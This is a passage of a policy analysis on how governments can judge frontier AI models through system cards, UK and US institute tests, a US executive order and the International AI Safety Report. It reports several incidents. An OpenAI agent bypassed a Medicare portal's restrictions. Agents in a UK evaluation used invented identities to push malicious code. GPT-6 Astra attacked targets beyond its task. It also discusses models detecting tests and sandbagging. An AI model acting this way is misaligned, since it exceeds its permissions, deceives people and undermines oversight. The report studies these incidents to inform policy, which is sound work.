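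The order of the release stages also affects who has time to read the card. According to the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI first offered the model through its API, its coding tools and Office add-ins, and planned to add it to its consumer apps later. An education ministry worried about pupils using the Grok app therefore had time to read the card before the model reached the app, while a financial regulator worried about software written with Grok had no such time.

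### The Medicare disclosure

A card published on release day also cannot cover later problems, or what a model does while its developer is still testing it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed files that were not public, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

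OpenAI discovered this in mid-August. It was reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch, gives most of the dates from which these intervals come:

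| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery | 18 June to mid-August | About 58 |
| From the discovery to the email | Mid-August to 10 September | About 26 |
| From the breach to the email | 18 June to 10 September | 84 |
| From the email to Australia's signals directorate | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| From the email to Services Australia's first request for details | 10 to 22 September | 12 |
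| From the breach to the public announcement | 18 June to 24 September | 98 |

More than two-thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. Better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government might have shortened that period, but faster notification would not have. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

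OpenAI chose to wait the other 26 days or so. The company said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An incomplete report can send an agency looking in the wrong place, but Services Australia could have started checking the portal with only its name and the date. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, which limits the harm in this case, but Australia could not have known that in August either.

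Australia's response was also slow. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September, and the news took four more days to reach the Australian Signals Directorate. A government can shorten this part of the delay itself by giving developers a contact that someone monitors around the clock and telling staff where to pass such reports.

During those 84 days OpenAI published the two GPT-5.6 cards and the Astra card, the last of them a week before it wrote to Australia. In the June card it disclosed that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted, although it rarely did so. Officials can learn from such a finding that a type of incident is possible, but not that one has happened on their own server. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes the agent as a "research model", so it may not have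 had a card.

### Dated updates

Even an accurate system card published on time describes a model at one moment. OpenAI replaced the default version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 3 October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the new version with the one from 15 August and reported that unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations, such as those with distressed users, had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent. A health ministry still relying on the original card would have thought ChatGPT handled these conversations much worse than it did.

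Developers also make mistakes. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer medical questions, because it had set up the test wrongly. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days. xAI took five days to correct the scores in its Grok 4.6 card for a hacking test and a test of how the model responds to requests about self-harm. Neither company gave the old scores in its list of changes, so readers need a copy of the first version to see whether the corrected scores are better or worse.

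Some updates change how readers should interpret a result. Six days after the Astra launch, OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section that the absence of observed failures did not show the model was reliable in every setting. A ministry that quoted the section before then would have missed the caution.

OpenAI dates such changes more thoroughly than the other developers here. It keeps the Astra changelog, and in April 2026 it added a dated note to the GPT-5.5 card when it described the safeguards for API customers (OpenAI, 2026). Its *Deployment safety* page also collects later additions, including a 29 October update on GPT-6 Luna. These additions can be hard to find by name; OpenAI documents GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, in an addendum to the Astra card, where a buyer of Terra might not think to look.

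xAI dates its corrections to the Grok 4.6 card. Google revises its cards too, but because its list has only the latest date, officials have to compare saved copies to find out when something changed. Anthropic sometimes revises its conclusions between launches, as it did in August 2026 when it raised its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models, so officials need to follow its risk reports as well as its cards.

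## What the UK and US institutes test and publish

Officials who doubt a system card can turn to the results of government institutes, which have no product to sell. Australia's signals directorate used institute results as a second source when it updated its advice on Claude Mythos Preview. But UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, depend on developers for early access and publish only part of what they learn.

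### How an institute tests an unreleased model

The process starts with a voluntary agreement. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

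The developer then supplies a version of the model, which may be unfinished and often has weaker safeguards than the one customers get. UK AISI can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers. The Decoder reports that CAISI's newer agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

Next, the institute's staff set the model tasks. UK AISI uses two main types to test hacking. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, it has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Staff limit the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model can use on each attempt, which limits how long it can work.

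The institute shares its findings with the developer, which may have time to fix a problem before launch. A foreign government sees only what someone decides to publish. If nothing is published, its officials can't tell whether the institute found nothing, found something too sensitive to publish or never tested the model.

### Seven public reports from CAISI

CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but few are public. The table lists reports from either institute that mainly give results for named models, starting with the two joint reports of late 2024.

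| Published | Models | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Yes | Yes |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Yes | Yes |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Yes | |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | Yes |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview, with GPT-5.5 | | Yes |
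| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | | Yes |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Yes | Yes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | | Yes |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | | Yes |

CAISI has published seven reports and UK AISI at least nine, including three they produced together. The UK AISI count may be missing some reports because the institute publishes in several formats.

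CAISI had published five of its seven reports by early May 2026, when it put its number of evaluations at more than 40. If each report counts as one evaluation, at most one in eight had led to a public report. This ratio is rough because CAISI may have counted its work on several DeepSeek models as several evaluations. Some of the unpublished evaluations covered models that companies had not yet released.

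Five of CAISI's seven public reports concern Chinese open-weight models. The other two date from 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Since then, it has published no report of its own on a closed American model, although its agreements are with American developers. By contrast, seven of UK AISI's nine reports concern closed American models.

CAISI's pattern has a practical reason, since the centre needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model and reveals no trade secrets when it publishes. But the centre also has a national mission. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's web page for the centre under its new name, gives it the job of assessing American and "adversary" systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

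CAISI announced in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. This may be accurate, and a foreign ministry choosing between an American and a Chinese model could check much of it by running the models itself. But the ministry could not read an equally detailed CAISI report on the American model.

### The order to stop publishing

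In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Gizmodo expected the centre to keep testing models internally. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross that month asking that CAISI be allowed to publish as much of its research as possible.

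Even after the order, CAISI released two reports in July, both on Chinese models. So officials either relaxed the order within weeks or never applied it to those models.

One of the July reports, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is a 21-page document that a small government can use. CAISI found the model's general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. NIST (2026) also warned that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards. NIST put the assessment online on 17 July, a month after the model's release and nine days after the date on the report's cover.

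Even the reports on Chinese models may have become less complete. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in these models. An education ministry considering DeepSeek or Kimi for schools would probably want those results more than the hacking scores.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and his successor resigned in July. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Other governments therefore can't count on CAISI to publish its next report, though none of this shows that its published measurements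 are wrong.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what an institute can add to a system card. AISI tested the model on capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The figure is an average over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each, but UK AISI did not give the number of tasks, so readers can't work out how precise it is. Each task also tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of actions across several computers.

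The institute's main cyber range, The Last Ones, tests that combination. It simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and UK AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

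Several features made the task easier than a real attack. Staff told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start, so it did not have to break in. The network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

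However, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. A patient attacker who used more tokens might therefore do better than the published result.

### What ten runs can establish

Three successes in ten runs suggest a success rate of 30 per cent, but ten runs are too few to measure that rate well. A model that succeeds half the time could easily get the same result by chance, and so could a model that succeeds one time in seven.

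An exact 95 per cent interval shows how wide the range is. Let p be the model's true success rate on this network, and assume that the runs are independent. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − (1−p)¹⁰ − 10p(1−p)⁹ − 45p²(1−p)⁸ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.067. The upper end is the value at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

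(1−p)¹⁰ + 10p(1−p)⁹ + 45p²(1−p)⁸ + 120p³(1−p)⁷ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.652. So the result is compatible with any true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The July report on Kimi K3 gave more results for the same network. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts using the method above.

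| Model | Full attacks completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Most reliable model in the July report | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

The rise from three successes to six in these runs does not alone show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes in either direction would still occur about 37 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

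The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, the operational technology range that the April version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts, which makes an improvement more likely. The average number of steps completed is often a better guide than the number of full successes, because it also reflects how far the failed runs got. In the July report, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. This supports the claim that Kimi K3 was well behind, even though its interval in the table overlaps with all the others.

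Ten runs can show that an attack is possible, because it takes only one success to do so. They may also be enough for a government deciding whether to issue a warning. At a true success rate of 7 per cent, someone who tried ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. That holds only if nobody notices the failed attempts, so the absence of defenders in the test matters more to the result than the small number of runs.

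A government would need many more runs to know how much risk had grown between two versions. Thirty successes in 100 runs would narrow the interval to about 21 to 40 per cent. But extra runs on the same network would not show what happens on a network with defenders.

Models have also reached the limits of UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. To track progress, the institute estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But only six tasks in the set take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a low token limit. The institute is building harder tests, including cyber ranges with defenders.

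### Tests with the safeguards off

In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken actions against real people and organisations on the internet during one of its own evaluations. Its *Incident Report* describes how staff ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges in late July. The institute counted 19 such actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

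In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of harm.

Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, both common practice in such tests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve by legitimate means. UK AISI admitted that it had no system designed to monitor the runs as they happened.

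These conditions limit what a government can conclude about the product on sale, because customers get models with the classifiers on, and the classifiers might have blocked some or all of the 19 actions. The report is still evidence about the underlying models, because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. It is also relevant to organisations that have special access with fewer safeguards, and to developers that use such models internally.

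The incident does not give a reliable rate, because the runs were not independent. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 it took part in, or about one in five. But most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The method used for The Last Ones would therefore give a falsely precise answer.

UK AISI's September findings on GPT-6 Astra need similar care because the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, this time entirely in simulation. The Next Web reported that month that Astra attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, in about 29 per cent of runs, compared with about 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the newer model was more likely to exceed its instructions in that setting. It does not show how often the version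 sold to a bank would do so, because that version has the classifiers on and may differ from the one UK AISI received.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards were off. This is a fair way to compare ability, but the public versions of the American models have safeguards meant to block attacks, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. A police force worried about ordinary criminals might therefore have more reason to worry about Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

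### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 moved the main responsibility for American testing from CAISI to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). These agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of.

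The order requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days.

Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. With GPT-5.6, for example, the government's access would have come before the 13-day preview for partners.

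Developers can refuse to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the arrangement could leave gaps if large developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The classified process also covers only hacking, not biological weapons.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and then decided not to publish it. On 4 August it discussed the contents with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public did not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. The tests and thresholds are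 classified, but according to The Next Web, the framework itself is not.

Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, requested the records under freedom of information law and sued for them. In September the government released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two senior technology officials involved in the discussions. The group planned to continue its lawsuit.

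The order gives foreign governments no role in this testing. It allows the agencies to share assessments with AI developers and researchers where appropriate, but its section on testing does not mention allied states. Officials in Nairobi or Ottawa might not learn that a developer submitted a model for review unless the developer tells them.

### The case for secrecy and the reply

The White House did not explain why it is keeping the tests secret when Semafor asked (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*), but there are serious security reasons to do so. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models on them, and the scores would mean little. A test might also use unfixed software flaws or reveal which attacks the NSA finds hard to detect. Published thresholds could help a developer keep a model just below them.

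A less dramatic explanation, from a column in Semafor, is that officials do not yet have much to hide because the methods are so new. If so, publishing early could commit them to a poor standard.

One critic, De Mooy (2026), agrees in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that security justifies keeping some technical details classified. She points out that the US government has for decades published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She thinks officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review, and report each year how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

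The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that independent research centres with security clearance check the assessments, which would provide a second opinion while keeping the details secret.

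The critics have the better argument about publishing outcomes. Announcing that a model went through a 20-day review and received conditions would not reveal any test questions. It might tell spies which models are worth stealing, but developers already advertise their most capable models, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Even a short notice would help a government without access, because its officials would know that someone had reviewed the model.

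### Joint tests by the international network

Governments can also take part in testing through the ten-member international network of AI safety institutes. The network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. This work matters to governments outside the UK and US because system cards often leave out performance in local languages.

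*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examined who did what in each exercise and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the language exercise, for example, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests in the exercise on agents.

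No record was found that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the three exercises, though both did substantial work. Canada translated and annotated material and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Kenya analysed the answers in Kiswahili and later created new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought risks that matter in Kenya into the exercise. But the institute leading that exercise ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own tools.

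Automated scoring in the agent exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring system. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of work caused the errors.

The public records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles in this division of work or had no alternative, and the report on the pilot names only the institutes that led it. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain the division. Either country could also have run a model privately without leaving a public record.

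Kenyan officials helped to write tests for fraud in Kiswahili, but nothing on record shows that they could run those tests on a new model themselves. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025, so the results predate the 2026 models that these governments now have to judge.

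## Whether the International AI Safety Report can guide a national decision

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and does not assess individual models. Kenya and Canada, which both worked on the joint tests, each have an expert on the panel that advises on the report.

### Who writes the report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 asked for the International AI Safety Report. The UK government commissioned it, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. Staff at UK AISI help run the report's secretariat. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026.

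Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it, most of them from universities and research organisations. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept. The reviewers for the second edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose own system cards the report cites.

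Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia, each nominated a member of the report's panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The survey by Schwab and colleagues covers sixteen jurisdictions outside the UK and the EU, and all but Peru, South Africa and Taiwan had a nominee.

The panel members gave only technical feedback, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A minister can cite it as a careful summary by experts but not as an agreement between 29 governments.

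The United States is missing from the list. Bengio said it had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Its reasons are unclear. Its absence weakens the report's political standing more than its evidence, because researchers at American universities helped write the report and American companies produced many of the documents it cites.

The newer edition of the International AI Safety Report draws on research published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. It is limited to risks from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. A welfare ministry worried about biased decisions would therefore find less about them in the newer edition.

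### Updates between editions

Bengio's team published two shorter updates between the first and second editions. One came out in October 2025, and the team argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. An update can correct outdated information sooner, but its writers still have to wait for others to produce the evidence.

Governments can also consult a newer review, the preliminary report that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI released on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). It covers some subjects that Bengio's team left out, including human rights and child safety. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so officials should not treat the two reports as entirely independent.

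### Shared terms, confidence and disagreement

The report's glossary can be very useful to a small ministry. It explains, for example, that an uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and how well others do it without one, perhaps using only the internet. An official who knows the term can ask a developer whether it ran such a study, instead of asking whether its model is "safe".

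Some terms in the International AI Safety Report have different meanings elsewhere. The report uses "systemic risks" for harms that come from many people and organisations using AI, such as job losses, while the EU's AI Act uses the term for risks from the abilities of the most powerful models. Officials who borrow from both texts when drafting a rule need to say which meaning they intend.

The International AI Safety Report mostly expresses confidence in words. It describes the use of AI for scams and fraud as well documented, but says that systematic data on how common it is remain limited. It also describes "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises the overall risk from biological weapons. An official can tell from these phrases which evidence is stronger, but not whether the report puts the chance of an attack at one in ten or one in a thousand.

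Small changes in wording also matter. The second edition states that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), describes systems completing some tasks that would take "multiple hours", without the word "reliably". Both statements can be true, since a model may succeed at a long task only some of the time. An official who read only the release would probably think these systems more capable than one who read the report.

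The report is particularly useful where experts disagree, because it explains why. Some researchers think that humans could permanently lose control of AI systems, possibly leading to human extinction, and others find this implausible. They disagree about which abilities future systems will have, whether the systems will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will put them to work. A government can do little about which abilities future systems will have, but it can do more about where they are used, for instance by limiting what an AI agent may do inside a power grid.

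### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while good evidence about their risks takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt rules that do not work and are hard to remove, but one that waits for firm evidence may let people suffer harm it could have prevented.

Rules based on computing power show the risk of acting early. Some governments, including California's, decide which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers. A model can therefore gain dangerous abilities without crossing a threshold based on training alone.

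Research on biological weapons shows the danger of waiting. The most direct evidence would come from having people try to make something dangerous with an AI model's help, but that could break national law or international treaties. Researchers use harmless substitutes instead, and their studies are slow, expensive and often small. By the time a study is finished, developers may have released much more capable models.

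Governments have options besides passing a permanent law or waiting, which makes the dilemma less severe. They can take cheap steps that they would not regret, as they did in April 2026 when they told organisations to install security updates. They can also decide in advance what evidence would lead to what action, as developers already do with the "if-then" commitments in their safety frameworks. For example, a health ministry could decide that if a government institute reports a successful AI attack on a well-defended network, hospitals must install critical updates within 48 hours. The ministry would then debate the cost and disruption before an emergency rather than during one.

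### Where the biological evidence comes from

One of the main findings of the February edition is that AI systems match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The report illustrates this with a graph comparing the best scores over time with expert performance. All the graph's data come from four developer documents: OpenAI's system cards for o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, and Google's model card for the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

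Three of these documents are the spring 2025 cards in which Reed and colleagues found many gaps. The graph makes the scores easier to compare, but it can't supply details the developers left out.

The International AI Safety Report marks with an asterisk every source published by an AI company or written mostly by AI company employees, so readers can check how often it relies on them. The table counts the sources it cites for eight claims about misuse and testing.

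| Claim in the February 2026 edition | Sources cited | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| The best models approach or exceed experts on weapons-related tests | 4 | 4 |
| Developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that models would help novices | 5 | 5 |
| In a recent uplift study, AI gave substantial help with harmless substitute tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect | 2 | 1 |
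| OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of experts at solving virology laboratory problems | 1 | 0 |
| Attackers are using developers' models in cyber operations | 5 | 5 |
| Leading models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test | 5 | 2 |
| Benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behaviour in the real world | 4 | 3 |

The first three claims rest entirely on developers' cards, and the card for Claude Opus 4 supports all three. An official who read that card and then found the same conclusion in the International AI Safety Report might feel more confident, but much of the evidence would be the same.

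The virology result is better independent evidence. It came mostly from researchers outside AI companies, who compared o3 with specialists on practical laboratory problems. But answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out, and some experts think the need for equipment, restricted materials and practical skill still stops most novices. The only uplift study in the table without an asterisk is an earlier one, which tested older models and found little or no effect. So by late 2025 outsiders had good evidence that models could provide a great deal of virology knowledge, but much weaker evidence that this knowledge would help a beginner build a weapon.

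The claim about cyberattacks depends on reports from companies, which can see what their customers ask the models to do. These reports are probably the best evidence available, but a government can't learn from them how many attackers use open-weight models on their own computers, where no company monitors their use.

### Where the evidence on testing comes from

The February edition also warns that tests before release have become less reliable, partly because models more often recognise that they are being tested. Two of the five sources for this are the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The other three have no asterisk. One of those three quotes reasoning in which o3 considers whether a task is checking if it will do badly on purpose in order to be released.

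A source without an asterisk may not be independent, because up to half of its authors can work for an AI company. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to study a closed model's full reasoning. Still, the finding that models recognise tests has broader support than the graph of biological scores. Developers also have little to gain from admitting it, since it makes their own safety results less convincing.

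Other studies support the same conclusion without depending on a model noticing anything. In one, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly changed, so a hospital that looked only at the scores would have missed the increase in errors.

The warning about tests also applies to the biological finding, which depends on such tests. Contamination can make a score too high, and sandbagging or weak elicitation can make it too low. Officials should therefore be careful about treating the scores in the graph as an upper or lower limit on what these models can do.

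### Should a ministry buy this model?

A health ministry can't use the International AI Safety Report to choose between two models. The report doesn't recommend products, and any model released in 2026 is too new for it to cover. The ministry needs the system cards, its own trials in local languages and a contract that specifies the safeguards.

The report is more helpful once the ministry has chosen a model and has to decide how staff should use it. In one study, after several months of working with AI, doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when this took extra effort. The ministry could therefore have doctors practise regularly without the system, and choose software that lets staff correct a mistake with one click. Evidence like this probably goes out of date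 more slowly than test scores, because it describes how people behave.

### Should a regulator restrict it?

The report can help a regulator decide whether a class of systems deserves attention. One study it cites rated 23 per cent of the best-performing AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins, as having a high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, so about 14 per cent of the best-performing tools had a high potential for misuse and were open to anyone. Another study found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

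These figures are some evidence of a problem, but not that a national ban would solve it. Researchers use many of the same tools to develop medicines. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a ban might stop a university laboratory but do little about someone who had already downloaded the files.

A regulator assessing a particular model needs evidence about that model and the legal power to act. The report provides neither. It might still help the regulator explain a decision to a court or parliament, for example by showing that experts take this kind of risk seriously.

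### Should a country prepare for this class of risk?

The International AI Safety Report gives its best guidance on biological threats. It lists measures that do not depend on which model an attacker uses. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Health agencies can improve their systems for detecting outbreaks, and governments can fund cleaner indoor air and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

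A simple calculation shows why a country can decide on such measures without knowing the exact risk. Let C be the yearly cost of preparing, L the loss from a major biological attack, r the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and p the probability of an attack in a given year. Preparing is worth the money if the expected saving exceeds the cost:

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a programme costs $2 million a year, an attack would cost the country $10 billion, and preparation would prevent 20 per cent of the loss. The programme then pays for itself if the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the International AI Safety Report does not estimate the yearly chance of an attack. But officials only have to judge whether the chance is above that threshold, which is much easier than estimating it precisely. The same measures would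 also help against natural outbreaks and attackers who don't use AI, so the real threshold is lower.

The calculation works less well for expensive or harmful measures. If a government wanted to close part of its biotechnology industry, C would be enormous, and the decision would depend heavily on numbers that nobody has.

### How old the evidence is

The February edition was published about two months after its cutoff for new research, so in one sense it was already out of date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 63 days after publication. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the newest research in the report was nine months old.

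Developers released many other models after the February edition, including the 14 that the Free Systems website lists for July to September 2026. Not all of them set records, but Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra alone changed what governments had to worry about.

Some of the report's reassurances have also become less reliable. The report said that when models tried to get round human oversight, they usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Yet the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal in June 2026 went unnoticed for about two months. One incident does not disprove a claim about what usually happens, and it is not clear that the agent was trying to hide. But an official who quoted the February text that summer would have given ministers too reassuring a picture.

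### Standing policy and how governments have used the report

Defenders of the report can fairly reply that it is meant to inform standing policy, not to judge new releases. Such policy includes what staff a regulator needs, which powers it should have and which emergencies a country should plan for. Officials who want to know about a new model can read its system card.

This is a good reply for the parts of the report that change slowly. Developers still know far more about their models than governments do, and tests before release still miss problems. A country could design an AI agency around those facts without worrying much about when the report was published. The reply is weaker for statements about what current systems can't do, since standing policy often depends on them too. A government that assumed in February that AI agents could handle only short tasks would have made its five-year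 cybersecurity plan too lax.

Governments have mostly presented the report as background. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, describes the report as scientific information to support policymaking. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that the report should help policymakers and others shape national strategies. These statements show that governments want officials to read the report, but not that it has changed a law or a budget.

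When Australia and other governments had to warn the public about Claude Mythos Preview in April, those that named their sources cited Anthropic and UK AISI. They needed facts about one model within days. The International AI Safety Report could not have provided them, because it had come out two months before and reviewed earlier research.

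## What EU and US state laws make public

Laws in the EU and California now require developers to disclose some facts about each new model. Under each law, developers publish some information on a public website, send some only to a regulator, and keep some to themselves unless a regulator asks for it. A country outside the law's jurisdiction normally gets only what is on the website.

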